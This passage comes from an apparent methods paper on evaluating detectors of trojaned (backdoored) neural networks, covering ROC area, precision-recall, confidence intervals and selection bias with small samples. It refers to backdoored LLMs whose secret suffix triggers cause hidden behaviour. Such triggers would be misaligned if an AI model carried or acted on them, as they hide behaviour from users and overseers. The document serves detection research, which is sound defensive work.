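*c* = (1 − *p*)*h*(*t*) / [*p* *f*(*t*) + (1 − *p*)*h*(*t*)],

which is the chance that a network with a score of *t* is clean. In the simplest case, each value of *c* has exactly one best threshold, and the match between them depends on the detector's own score distributions.

The real costs are unknown, so the next step is to average the lowest loss over many possible costs. This requires weights. Suppose we weight each threshold by how common that score is among all networks, which is *p* *f*(*t*) + (1 − *p*)*h*(*t*). This weight cancels the denominator in the formula for *c*, and the average loss becomes

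*p*(1 − *p*) × [∫ *h*(*t*)(1 − TPR(*t*)) d*t* + ∫ *f*(*t*) FPR(*t*) d*t*].

Each integral is the chance that a random clean network outscores a random trojaned one, which is 1 − θ, where θ is the population area. The average loss is therefore 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − θ). A larger area means a lower average loss, but only when the weights come from the detector's own scores.

The normal model with equal spread shows how much these weights can differ. The table gives the share of the weight that falls on cases where neither error is more than three times as bad as the other, assuming trojaned and clean networks are equally common.

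| Area | Weight on moderate costs |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 83% |
| 0.90 | 32% |
| 0.99 | 7% |

A good detector gives most networks a score at which they are almost certainly clean or almost certainly trojaned. Such a score is the best threshold only for a user who considers one kind of error much worse than the other, so a good detector's area is mostly an average over such users. An area of 0.70 and one of 0.99 are therefore averages over two very different groups of hypothetical users. Hand likens comparing them to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then comparing the numbers.

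Hand's alternative is the *H measure*, which uses the same weights for every classifier. By default the weight on *c* is 6*c*(1 − *c*), which is largest when the two errors are equally serious and falls to zero when *c* is 0 or 1. He then rescales the average loss so that a perfect classifier gets 1 and a useless one gets 0. With six networks of each kind, H is 0.57 for Detector 1 and 0.75 for Detector 2, although their areas are equal. Hand admits that the default weights are partly arbitrary, and recommends that researchers who know more about how serious each error is also report a version with their own weights.

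### A coherent reading of the area

Flach and colleagues accept Hand's algebra but reject the assumption that users always find the best threshold. Some users have never heard of ROC curves, and the best threshold on one set of data may not be the best on another. They therefore consider someone who chooses a threshold without regard to how serious each kind of error is for her. She uses the score of a randomly chosen case as the threshold, and every value of the skew is equally likely.

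The average loss is then easy to calculate. The skew averages one half, so the loss at a given threshold averages (1 − TPR + FPR)/2. Suppose the random network is equally likely to be trojaned or clean:

- If it is clean, the TPR at its score averages θ and the FPR averages one half.
- If it is trojaned, the TPR averages one half and the FPR averages 1 − θ.

Putting these together gives

average loss = (1 − θ)/2 + 1/4.

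The loss ranges from 1/4 for a perfect ranking to 3/4 for a completely reversed one. Even a perfect detector has some loss because its user often chooses a bad threshold. The thresholds follow the same distribution that Hand objected to, but the costs no longer depend on them, so the weights on costs are the same for every detector.

There is also a version for finite samples, which amounts to placing a threshold in every gap between scores and at both ends. Twelve distinct scores give 13 thresholds. TPR minus FPR averages 1/3 over these thresholds for both invented detectors, so the average loss is (1 − 1/3)/2 = 1/3 for each. The results are quite different when the user always has the best threshold for her skew:

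| Measure | Detector 1 | Detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.861 | 0.861 |
| Average loss, threshold unrelated to costs | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Average loss, best threshold for each skew | 0.111 | 0.069 |
| H measure | 0.57 | 0.75 |

The disagreement is therefore about how users set thresholds. Hand assumes that users know exactly where to set them, which would require knowing both score distributions. In the reply, users ignore their costs completely, which nobody would do on purpose. Real users are somewhere in between, and those with few labelled networks may be far from the best threshold, because a threshold that works on a few networks can fail on others. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) suggest choosing the threshold-setting method that fits what is known about the intended use, then comparing expected losses under that method.

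Both derivations treat the area as a summary of costs. Flach and colleagues point out that Hand's criticism does not affect the area's ordinary meaning as a measure of ranking, which involves no costs. A researcher can ignore the dispute if she claims only that a detector ranks a trojaned network above a clean one 86% of the time, but not if she also claims that the detector with the larger area will cost its users less.

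### When only low false positive rates matter

A site with 100,000 clean models would have 5,000 false alarms at an FPR of 5%. Its manager might care only about the far left of the ROC curve, and two measures restrict attention to that part:

- The *TPR at a fixed FPR* is the highest TPR among thresholds whose FPR does not exceed a chosen limit, such as 1%.
- The *partial area* is the area under the curve from an FPR of zero up to the chosen limit. Dividing it by the limit gives the average TPR over that range.

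The average TPR up to an FPR of 1/3 is 0.67 for Detector 1 and 0.83 for Detector 2, so the partial area distinguishes the two detectors even though the full area cannot. Hand cites McClish (1989) and Dodd and Pepe (2003) for such restricted areas.

These measures suit the download site well, but they need many clean networks. With ten, the measured FPR can be 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, but not 1%, so the "TPR at 1% FPR" is the share of trojaned networks that score above the highest-scoring clean one. Estimating where the top 1% of clean scores begins requires a sample that includes some of those scores, and ten random clean networks have only a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of including at least one. On average, one in eleven clean networks in the population scores above the highest of a random ten, so the measured TPR would correspond to an FPR nearer to 9% than 1%, and in any one test the true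 FPR could be higher still.

The result also depends heavily on a single network. Lowering Detector 1's score for one clean network from 0.62 to 0.37 raises the TPR at an FPR of zero from 50% to 83%, but raises the area only from 0.861 to 0.917. The area is steadier because it uses all the clean networks, although most of them provide little information about performance at very low false positive rates.

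A researcher with ten clean networks could use a wider range, such as a partial area up to an FPR of 30%, which depends on the three highest-scoring clean networks. She should choose the limit before seeing the scores, because a different limit may favour a different detector. The Trojan Detection Challenge had about 500 clean test networks in its detection track, so an FPR of 1% would have been about five false alarms, which is enough for a rough estimate.

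A very high area does guarantee something about low false positive rates. To the left of an FPR of *u*, the curve is never higher than the TPR at *u*. The area above the curve is therefore at least *u* × (1 − TPR), which gives

TPR at *u* ≥ 1 − (1 − area)/*u*.

The Challenge winner's area of 0.9998 implies a TPR of at least about 98% at an FPR of 1% on the test networks. For an area of 0.90, the formula gives a negative lower bound on the TPR at that FPR, which is uninformative.

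Some users also care about the rest of the curve. McDermott and colleagues recommend the full area when misses do much more harm than false alarms, as in early screening for cancer. The cutoff will probably be low in such cases, so mistakes among low scores matter most. An agency that checks ten purchased models for a critical system might accept three false alarms to find one more trojan.

### When trojans are rare

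Someone who has just received a warning wants to know the *precision*, the share of flagged networks that really are trojaned. It depends on the prevalence:

precision = *p* × TPR / [*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR].

Suppose a detector has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, and one network in 1,000 is trojaned. Among 100,000 networks, it flags 90 of the 100 trojaned ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones, so its precision is 90/5,085, or 1.8%. On a test set that is half trojaned, the same detector has a precision of 95%. Under the normal model with equal spread, its area would be 0.98 in both cases, and a buyer might expect very few false alarms from that figure.

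Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues (2025), in *Partial VOROS*, turn a minimum precision α (alpha) into a condition on the operating point:

TPR ≥ [α(1 − *p*) / ((1 − α)*p*)] × FPR.

They cite a survey of critical care physicians in South Korea, whose median minimum precision for a hospital alarm system was 28.5%. To reach that precision when one network in 1,000 is trojaned, a detector with a TPR of 0.9 would need an FPR of 0.23% or less. Their own measure considers only operating points that have enough precision and do not produce more alarms than staff can handle, then accounts for the consequences of both false alarms and missed cases. It suits a hospital that knows its patients and its staffing. But it requires knowing the numbers of positive and negative cases in advance, and the developer of a general-purpose detector does not have that information.

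The objection is right that users can't learn from the area how likely a flagged network is to be trojaned. Precision on the test set isn't a good substitute, because it depends on how many trojaned networks the researchers chose to train. If researchers report the TPR and FPR, users can calculate the precision for their own prevalence, provided both rates were measured on enough networks. A detector with low precision can still be useful. In this example, a flagged network is about 18 times as likely to be trojaned as a random one, so a quick detector could select 5% of the networks for a slower and more reliable check.

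### Precision-recall curves

Many researchers prefer the *precision-recall curve* when positive cases are rare. It plots precision against recall (another name for the TPR), and the area under it is roughly the *average precision*. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to measures for image analysis, warns that the ROC area neglects precision when one class is rare. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) says the ROC area can be deceptive under severe imbalance, because a low FPR can still mean many false positives. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects the ROC area for the same reason and instead measures recall under a limit on the share of detections that are false.

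McDermott and colleagues dispute the general claim that average precision is better for comparing models when classes are imbalanced. They searched over 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the claim, 167 of them without a citation. Of the 257 that did cite something, 135 cited no paper that actually makes it. They also compare the two measures mathematically. Take the score of a random trojaned network as the threshold. Then

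area = 1 − the average of FPR,

average precision = 1 − (1 − *p*) × the average of (FPR / share of all networks flagged).

Apart from the fixed factor for prevalence, average precision differs from the area under the ROC curve only in dividing by the share of networks flagged. This share is small at high thresholds, so false positives there count for more. Average precision therefore favours detectors that make few mistakes among their highest scores, at any prevalence.

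For example, Detector 1 scores one clean network at 0.62, just above a trojaned one at 0.55, and another clean network at 0.26, just above a trojaned one at 0.22. Swapping either pair raises the area from 31/36 to 32/36. With equal class sizes, swapping the higher pair raises the average precision from 0.883 to 0.917, but swapping the lower pair raises it only to 0.897. The higher pair deserves more weight if false alarms are expensive, and McDermott and colleagues recommend average precision in some cases of that kind, such as choosing candidate molecules for costly laboratory tests.

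They also found that average precision can favour one group of cases over another. They simulated two groups, one with 5% positive cases and the other with 1%. Selecting improvements by average precision mainly helped the group with more positives, and in one version of the simulation it worsened the ranking within the other group. Selecting by ROC area helped both groups. The same problem could arise in a collection of networks with two architectures if trojans were more common in one architecture than in the other.

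Average precision is also hard to compare between studies. Random scores have an average precision close to the prevalence, so a value of 0.5 means no skill when half the test networks are trojaned but great skill when one in 1,000 is. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* notes that the ROC area has a fixed baseline. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, makes the same point about comparisons between datasets. It uses average precision to select models, because a screening tool depends on its highest scores, and also reports the ROC area.

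*Resolving power* (2023) explains that the two measures can disagree about which detector is better only when the detectors' curves cross. It also warns that precision-recall curves from small samples are imprecise, especially when classes are very imbalanced. With equal class sizes, the average precision is 0.88 for the invented Detector 1 and 0.92 for the invented Detector 2. If we recalculate the precision for one trojaned network in 1,000, these fall to 0.50 and 0.83, almost exactly the detectors' TPRs at an FPR of zero. At such a low prevalence, even one false alarm among six clean networks implies a precision below 1%, so almost the whole average comes from thresholds above every clean score. If Detector 1's clean network at 0.62 had scored 0.37, its average precision would also have been 0.83. With so few clean networks, adjusting the precision for rare trojans makes the average precision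 depend on the highest-scoring clean network, as the TPR at 1% FPR does.

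## How uncertain the area is with few networks

With *m* trojaned and *n* clean networks, the area can only be a multiple of 1/(*mn*), or of half that when scores tie. These steps are 1/36, or 0.028, for Detector 1's twelve networks and 0.01 for ten networks of each kind. If the true area is 0.9, an area measured with ten networks of each kind is typically off by about 0.07, so the second decimal place of a result such as 0.87 is unreliable.

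The fine steps make the area look more precise than it is, because the pairs share networks. Lowering Detector 1's score for one clean network from 0.62 to 0.37, for instance, corrects two pairs at once. If the 36 pairs were independent observations, the standard error of the area would be √(0.861 × 0.139/36) = 0.058, but it is actually about twice that.

### The variance of the area

The sample area is an average over *mn* pairs, so its variance is the average covariance between one pair and another, over all (*mn*)² combinations of two pairs. *An unbiased rank-based estimator of the Mann-Whitney variance* sorts these combinations by the networks they share. Six networks of each kind give 36² = 1,296 combinations:

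| Networks that the two pairs share | Combinations | With 6 + 6 | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | *mn* | 36 | θ(1 − θ) |
| only the clean one | *mn*(*m* − 1) | 180 | *Q*₁ − θ² |
| only the trojaned one | *mn*(*n* − 1) | 180 | *Q*₂ − θ² |
| neither | *mn*(*m* − 1)(*n* − 1) | 900 | 0 |

Here θ is the true area, *Q*₁ is the chance that two random trojaned networks both outscore the same clean one, and *Q*₂ is the chance that one random trojaned network outscores two random clean ones. Adding up the rows and dividing by (*mn*)² gives

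variance = [θ(1 − θ) + (*m* − 1)(*Q*₁ − θ²) + (*n* − 1)(*Q*₂ − θ²)] / (*mn*).

This formula is exact when the networks are independent and ties never occur. However, *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ depend on the shapes of the two score distributions, which nobody knows. Hanley and McNeil filled the gap by assuming exponential distributions, for which

*Q*₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and *Q*₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ).

For a true area of 0.9, *Q*₁ is 0.818 and *Q*₂ is 0.853. With ten networks of each kind, the variance is (0.09 + 9 × 0.008 + 9 × 0.043)/100 = 0.0055, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.074.

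| Networks per class | Standard error | 1.96 standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.074 | 0.145 |
| 50 | 0.032 | 0.063 |
| 500 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

The exponential assumption matters little here. If both kinds of score are instead normal with equal spread, the standard error with ten of each is 0.070.

The variance of the sample area also has an upper limit, θ(1 − θ)/*k*, that holds for any distributions, where *k* is the number of networks of the scarcer kind. Matching each of these networks with a different network of the other kind gives *k* pairs with no network in common, so the share of them in the right order has variance θ(1 − θ)/*k*. The sample area is the average of this share over all possible matchings, and averaging cannot raise the variance. In the worst case, 36 pairs from six networks of each kind estimate the area only as precisely as six independent pairs would. Hanley and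 McNeil's formula gives Detector 1 a standard error of 0.114 from its 36 pairs, about the same as nine independent pairs would give.

### The scarcer class limits precision

Adding clean networks, which are often easier to obtain than trojaned ones, makes up for a shortage of trojaned networks only up to a point. As the number of clean networks *n* grows, the variance approaches (*Q*₂ − θ²)/*m*, where *m* is the number of trojaned networks. With ten networks of each kind and a true area of 0.9, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of 0.074. Adding 490 clean networks would lower it to 0.065. Adding three networks of each kind instead would lower it to 0.064.

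The exponential assumption exaggerates this contrast because it makes trojaned scores more variable than clean ones. Under the normal model with equal spread, the 490 extra clean networks would reduce the standard error to 0.048, about the same as with twenty networks of each kind. This is a real improvement, but it would take 490 more training runs if each clean network had to be trained.

Tasche simulated the same imbalance for credit scores, with a few borrowers who defaulted and 250 who did not. In his first run with five defaulters, the sample area was 0.57 and the 95% interval ran from 0.33 to 0.81, even though the area came from 1,250 pairs. In his first run with 45 defaulters, the interval ran from 0.60 to 0.76.

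The total sample size can therefore be a poor guide to precision. Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)*, proposed an interval that requires only a published area and the total number of cases. It worked quite well in their simulations with classes of equal size. When one class was nine times as large as the other, the median coverage of the nominal 95% interval, meaning how often it contained the true area, fell to 76%.

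### Three answers from the same twelve networks

The simplest interval for Detector 1 is the sample area plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 0.861 ± 0.224, or 0.64 to 1.08. The upper limit is impossible because an area cannot exceed 1. Cutting the interval off at 1 removes the impossible values but does not correct the lower limit, which is also wrong.

The *logit interval* is calculated on a scale with no upper limit. The logit of *A* is ln(*A*/(1 − *A*)), which for Detector 1 is ln(31/5) = 1.82. Dividing the standard error by *A*(1 − *A*) converts it to this scale and gives 0.95. The interval is then 1.82 ± 1.87, or −0.05 to 3.70, which converts back to areas of 0.49 to 0.98. This interval stays between 0 and 1 and extends much further below the estimate than above it.

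The exact rank test gives only the probability that a useless detector would rank the networks at least this well. Detector 1 put five pairs in the wrong order. If it were useless, all 924 possible orderings would be equally likely, and 19 of them have five or fewer pairs in the wrong order, so the one-sided *p*-value is 19/924, or 0.021. The two-sided *p*-value also counts rankings equally far from chance in the other direction. It is 38/924, or 0.041, and is the one to compare with a 95% interval.

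The plain interval easily excludes 0.5, the rank test narrowly excludes it, and the logit interval just includes it. They disagree because the standard error depends on the true area, and each method handles this differently. The plain interval uses 0.114, the standard error for a true area of 0.861, in both directions. If the true area were 0.64, the standard error would be 0.165, and a sample area of 0.861 would be only 1.3 standard errors too high. That is not very surprising, so the plain interval's lower limit should be lower. The logit interval's lower limit is lower, but it is still calculated from the standard error at 0.861, and with twelve networks it is slightly too low. For a useless detector the standard error is √((*m* + *n* + 1)/(12*mn*)), or 0.173. The rank test doesn't need this standard error because it counts the orderings directly, but it gives no range of plausible areas.

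The difference between a lower limit of 0.49 and one just above 0.5 matters little. Twelve networks give moderate evidence that Detector 1 is better than chance, but they are too few to distinguish a mediocre detector from an excellent one.

### DeLong's variance

DeLong and colleagues (1988) estimate the variance from the scores themselves, without assuming exponential or normal distributions. Their method has three steps:

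- For each trojaned network, find the share of clean networks that it outscores. For each clean network, find the share of trojaned networks that outscore it.
- Calculate the sample variance of each of these two lists.
- Divide each variance by the number of networks in its list, and add the two results.

From lowest score to highest, Detector 1's trojaned networks outscore 3/6, 5/6, 5/6, 6/6, 6/6 and 6/6 of the clean ones. In the same order, the clean networks are outscored by 6/6, 6/6, 6/6, 5/6, 5/6 and 3/6 of the trojaned ones. Both lists have a mean of 0.861, the sample area, and in this example both have a variance of 0.038. DeLong's variance is therefore 0.038/6 + 0.038/6 = 0.0127, and the standard error is 0.112, close to the 0.114 from Hanley and McNeil's formula.

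Each list shows how much the area depends on which networks of one kind the researcher happened to train. If some trojaned networks outscore every clean one and others outscore only half, the area depends heavily on the choice of trojaned networks. Variation in the clean list likewise shows how much the area depends on the choice of clean networks.

*An unbiased rank-based estimator of the Mann-Whitney variance* states that DeLong's variance estimate can be biased in small samples. Its formulas imply that the estimate is too high on average, by about 7% when the true area is 0.9, there are ten networks of each kind, and Hanley and McNeil's assumptions hold. The paper's unbiased estimator gives Detector 1 a standard error of 0.102. *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* (2025) also derives an unbiased estimator. DeLong's method has a much larger problem when a detector makes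 no ranking mistakes.

### Perfect separation

If every trojaned network outscores every clean one, all the shares in DeLong's two lists equal 1. Neither list varies, so the estimated variance is zero and the interval runs from 1 to 1. Hanley and McNeil's formula also gives zero if we substitute the sample area of 1 for θ. The logit of 1 is infinite, so the logit interval doesn't exist.

The ordinary bootstrap fails in the same way. It draws six trojaned networks at random from the six available, allowing repeats, does the same for the clean ones, and calculates the area. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the areas form the interval. This works tolerably for Detector 1, where the bootstrap areas have a standard deviation of 0.110. But when the original classes don't overlap, they don't overlap in any resample either, so every bootstrap area is 1.

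The bootstrap is also limited with small samples because few different resamples are possible. Tasche cites counts of 462 for six scores, 126 for five and only ten for three. Running the bootstrap 10,000 times on three trojaned networks therefore repeats the same ten resamples of those networks.

With few networks, perfect separation can easily happen by chance. The labels of three trojaned and three clean networks can be ordered in 20 ways, so a useless detector has a 1 in 20 chance of separating them perfectly. The table gives the chance of perfect separation for different true areas, using the normal model with equal spread for 0.7 and 0.9.

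| Networks per class | True area 0.5 | True area 0.7 | True area 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 18% | 56% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 2% | 22% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | under 0.1% | 5% |

With three networks of each kind, a detector whose true area is 0.9 has a measured area of 1 more often than not. Whenever that happens, the DeLong and bootstrap intervals exclude the true area, so their coverage is at most 44%. With six networks of each kind, it is at most 78%.

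The rank test gives a more cautious result. With three networks of each kind and perfect separation, its two-sided *p*-value is 2/20, or 0.10. *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research* warns more generally that the test cannot reach a *p*-value below 0.05 with seven or fewer observations in total, however different the groups are.

### An interval that does not collapse

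The cure is to stop using the standard error at the sample area. Instead, take each possible true area θ in turn, calculate the standard error that θ would imply, and keep θ if the sample area lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. The interval consists of all the values kept. Newcombe (2005), in *Confidence intervals for an effect size measure based on the Mann–Whitney statistic*, compared several methods and recommended one of this kind, a modification of Hanley and McNeil's approach. With *N* = *m* + *n*, it uses

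variance at θ = θ(1 − θ) × [1 + (*N*/2 − 1) × ((1 − θ)/(2 − θ) + θ/(1 + θ))] / (*mn*).

For classes of equal size, this equals Hanley and McNeil's variance. Grolleau and colleagues give the same formula but use the sample area in it and extend the interval 1.96 standard errors on each side, so the interval again has zero width when the sample area is 1.

Suppose a detector separates six trojaned networks from six clean ones perfectly, so the sample area is 1. For a true area of 0.75, the formula gives a standard error of 0.147. The sample area is 1.7 standard errors above 0.75, so the interval includes 0.75. For a true area of 0.65, the standard error is 0.164 and the sample area is 2.1 standard errors above 0.65, so the interval excludes it. The lower limit of the interval is 0.69.

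| Networks per class, all pairs in the right order | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 to 1 |
| 6 | 0.69 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.80 to 1 |
| 20 | 0.90 to 1 |

A perfect result on twenty networks, ten from each class, is therefore compatible with a detector that ranks a fifth of all pairs wrongly. For Detector 1, Newcombe's method gives an interval of 0.52 to 0.97, which narrowly excludes 0.5, as does the rank test. The two methods agree because, at θ = 0.5 and with classes of equal size, Newcombe's formula gives exactly the variance that the rank test implies for a useless detector.

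A lower limit below 1 can still be far too optimistic. One version of the interval from Kottas and colleagues adds a correction of 1/(2*N*) on each side, so that it still has some width when the area is 1. For twelve perfectly separated networks, its lower limit would be 0.96.

### What simulations found about coverage

A simulation can check an interval by drawing many samples from distributions whose true area is known. Kottas and colleagues drew 10,000 samples for most of their methods. With twenty cases of each kind and a true area of 0.9, two versions of the plain interval covered the true area in 88% and 89% of samples. The logit interval had much better coverage, up to 96% in the small samples, but in 14 of the 10,000 it could not be calculated because the sample area was 1.

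Shu and Zou (2022), in *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies*, also found coverage close to 95% when they combined DeLong's variance with the logit scale. Their smallest samples for a single area had 63 cases in total.

Tasche went lower in one class, with a true area of 0.716 and continuous scores. He ran 100 experiments at each size and counted the intervals that contained it:

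| Defaulters (with 250 survivors) | Plain interval | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88 | 82 |
| 10 | 87 | 86 |
| 15 | 92 | 88 |
| 20 | 95 | 95 |

With only 100 experiments, each count could easily be off by three or more, so the difference between 88 and 87 is not meaningful. The shortfall in coverage with fewer than twenty defaulters is clearer, and the bootstrap never did better than the simpler method. When Tasche replaced the continuous scores with 17 rating grades, which produce many ties, coverage with five defaulters was 81 for the simpler method and 74 for the bootstrap.

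His simulation also shows that a small test can easily miss a detector that works. The rank test failed to distinguish the scores from useless ones in 57 of 100 experiments with five defaulters, 29 with ten and 10 with twenty. So with five trojaned networks, an interval that includes 0.5 is weak evidence against a detector.

These results favour the logit interval when there are about twenty or more networks of each kind and the detector makes some ranking mistakes. Newcombe's interval is safer for smaller tests, and for perfect separation at any size. Statisticians are still improving on these methods. *A New Approach to the Nonparametric Behrens–Fisher Problem With Compatible Confidence Intervals* proposes an interval based on the unbiased variance and the theoretical upper limit on the variance, which always stays between 0 and 1.

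A researcher can also start from the precision she wants and calculate how many networks she needs. Shu and Zou's formula gives 412 networks, half of each kind, for a detector with a true area of 0.9 to have an 80% chance of a lower confidence limit above 0.85. For a lower limit above 0.8, it gives about 135. Few studies of whole-network detectors have that many networks for any one setting.

### Choosing the best of many detectors

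All these intervals assume that the researcher tested one detector. She may instead try several layers of the network, a few distance measures and different sets of prompts, then report the version with the largest area. The sample area is unbiased for a detector fixed in advance, but the largest of several sample areas is too high on average.

Suppose twenty useless detectors give independent scores to ten trojaned and ten clean networks. Each sample area averages 0.5, with a standard error of √(21/1,200) = 0.132. The largest of twenty independent normal values lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest of the twenty areas averages about 0.5 + 1.87 × 0.132 = 0.75. This average is about 0.82 with six networks of each kind and 0.61 with fifty. With three of each, a useless detector has a 5% chance of separating the classes perfectly, so the chance that at least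 one of the twenty does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Variants of one method usually give similar scores, so the best area among twenty of them is inflated less than it would be if they were independent. The number of variants alone doesn't determine how much less, but a permutation test can measure the effect. The researcher shuffles the labels "trojaned" and "clean" among the networks, recalculates the area for all twenty variants and records the largest. She repeats this many times and counts how often the largest shuffled area reaches the one she wants to report. Shuffling only the labels keeps each network's twenty scores together, so the test accounts for the similarity between variants.

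The simplest correction is to multiply the best version's *p*-value by the number of versions tried. This is too strict when the versions are similar, but it shows how little a very small test can support. Perfect separation of five networks from five others has a one-sided *p*-value of 1/252, or 0.004, which becomes 0.08 if the researcher tried twenty versions. Either correction works only if she counts every version she tried, including those she abandoned early.

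### Comparing two detectors on the same networks

Two detectors tested on the same networks share much of their luck. A test set that happens to contain easy trojans will raise both areas, and this common error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Grolleau and colleagues write the variance of the difference as

variance(*A*₁ − *A*₂) = variance(*A*₁) + variance(*A*₂) − 2 × covariance(*A*₁, *A*₂),

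where the covariance is usually positive. DeLong's method estimates all three terms. An equivalent route is to subtract the two detectors' shares for each network, then apply the second and third steps of the method to these differences.

Suppose a revised version of Detector 1 gives the same scores, except that the clean network at 0.62 now scores 0.37. Two trojaned networks that scored below it now score above it, and no other pair of trojaned and clean networks changes order. The area rises by 0.056 to 33/36, or 0.917. DeLong's method gives this difference a standard error of 0.066. Treating the two areas as results from separate sets of networks would give 0.145, more than twice as much.

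Pairing therefore saves many test cases. Shu and Zou planned a comparison of two medical tests with areas of 0.80 and 0.92. They wanted an 80% chance that the lower limit for the difference would exceed 0.05. They needed 434 patients if they ignored the correlation between the two areas, but only 127 if the correlation was 0.8.

Comparing two separate intervals by eye is also a poor test of whether detectors differ, because the intervals can overlap even when the paired scores differ clearly. The intervals for Detector 1 and its revision overlap almost completely, and the paired comparison shows no clear difference either. The improvement is less than one standard error and comes entirely from one clean network.

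### Networks that are not independent

Every formula so far assumes that the networks are independent draws from the population of interest, but networks that share a base model or a training recipe are not independent. If a detector reacts strongly to something in one base model, it will give high scores to all the networks fine-tuned from it, so a single chance effect will appear in the test many times.

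The choice of models in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) raises the same problem, although the paper's detector scores prompts rather than whole networks. The researchers trained four trojaned models from a single base, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They also used two of five public models that another group had trojaned for a competition. All five start from Llama-2-7B and contain, in the paper's words, "essentially the same backdoor", each with a different secret suffix as the trigger. The researchers used only two because they expected the other three to behave almost identically. Someone who tested a whole-network detector on all five would learn little more than from testing it on one, but could still report a sample of five trojaned networks.

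Survey statisticians have a rule for how much such groups count. If each group has *g* members and the correlation between members is ρ (rho), then

effective number = actual number / (1 + (*g* − 1)ρ).

Here ρ is the correlation between the shares that DeLong's method uses. Twelve trojaned networks made from three base models, four from each, count as 12/2.5 = 4.8 independent networks if ρ is 0.5, and as three if ρ is 1. Making more variants of the same three bases cannot raise the effective number above 3/ρ, which is six when ρ is 0.5. DeLong's method still divides by twelve when computing the variance, so its interval is too narrow.

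A bootstrap can account for the grouping of variants by resampling whole base models, each with all its variants. But three base models allow only ten different resamples, which is too few for a trustworthy interval. With so few base models, it is better to report the area for each one separately and state how many there are.

A more serious problem arises when the base model differs between the classes. If every trojaned network comes from Llama and every clean one from Qwen, a detector that only recognises Llama will have an area of 1, and the confidence interval will not reveal the mistake. Researchers can prevent this by training a clean counterpart from each base, with the same recipe and harmless data. They can then check whether each trojaned network scores higher than the clean ones from its own base. The number of bases still limits how far the result can be generalised to new bases.

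## Choosing a threshold on the networks used for testing

A researcher who tries every threshold on her test networks and reports the accuracy at the best one will usually overstate how good her detector is. The area avoids this problem because calculating it involves no choice of threshold. But if she tries twenty detectors and reports only the largest area, she will usually overstate how good the detector with that area is.

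The usual way to choose is to maximise Youden's index, which is TPR minus FPR. With equal numbers of trojaned and clean networks,

accuracy = (1 + Youden's index)/2,

so the threshold with the highest index also has the highest accuracy.

### A useless detector with ten networks of each kind

Suppose a detector gives ten trojaned and ten clean networks scores that are unrelated to whether they contain trojans. Its area under the ROC curve averages 0.5, and any threshold fixed in advance has an average Youden index of zero and an average accuracy of 50%. If the threshold is instead chosen to maximize the index on those same twenty networks, the index averages 0.234 and the accuracy 62%.

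We can see why by lowering the threshold past one score at a time, as when drawing the ROC curve, and keeping a running count. The count goes up by 1 for each trojaned network and down by 1 for each clean one. After the threshold has passed *i* trojaned and *j* clean networks, the count is *i* − *j* and Youden's index is (*i* − *j*)/10. The count starts and ends at 0, and the best index is the highest count divided by 10.

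If no scores tie, all C(20,10) = 184,756 orderings of the networks are equally likely, where C(20,10) is the number of ways to choose 10 items from 20. We need to know how many of these orderings bring the count up to some level *k*. The *reflection principle* gives the answer:

- Take an ordering whose count reaches *k*, and find the first moment when it does.
- Swap the labels of all the networks after that moment, so that every later step up becomes a step down and the reverse.
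- The original count went from *k* down to 0, so the new one goes from *k* up to 2*k*.

Every sequence that ends at 2*k* must pass through *k* on the way, and swapping the labels back turns it into an ordering that ends at 0. The two sets therefore have the same size. A sequence of 20 steps that ends at 2*k* has 10 + *k* steps up, and there are C(20,10+*k*) of those. This gives

P(best index ≥ *k*/10) = C(20,10+*k*)/C(20,10).

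*Crossing the Kolmogorov–Smirnov Boundary* (Cui, Li and Liu, 2025) proves the general formula for two samples of equal size. The paper is about the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The one-sided version of this statistic equals the best Youden index.

The average of a whole number that is never negative equals the chance that it is at least 1, plus the chance that it is at least 2, and so on. Adding C(20,11) through C(20,20) gives 431,910, and dividing by 184,756 gives an average highest count of 2.34, so the average best index is 0.234. By the same formula, a useless detector reaches an accuracy of at least 70% in 21% of such tests, and at least 75% in 8%.

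| Networks per class | Average best index | Average accuracy at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 | 68% |
| 6 | 0.29 | 64% |
| 10 | 0.23 | 62% |
| 20 | 0.17 | 59% |
| 50 | 0.12 | 56% |
| 500 | 0.04 | 52% |

The excess falls roughly with the square root of the number of networks, so halving it takes about four times as many.

The bias is larger if the researcher also decides after seeing the results whether high or low scores are suspicious. *Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case* (Wei and Dudley, 2011) gives Gnedenko and Korolyuk's 1952 formula for the largest gap in either direction. With ten networks of each kind, the formula gives an average best index of 0.34 and an average accuracy of 67%.

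Extra clean networks can't fully make up for a shortage of trojaned ones here either. Suppose *j* of *n* clean networks outscore the only trojaned one. The best index is then 1 − *j*/*n*. For a useless detector, *j* is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to *n*, so the best index averages 0.5 however large *n* is. For other unequal class sizes, Cui and colleagues give a recursion that counts the orderings.

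### Why the same happens to detectors that work

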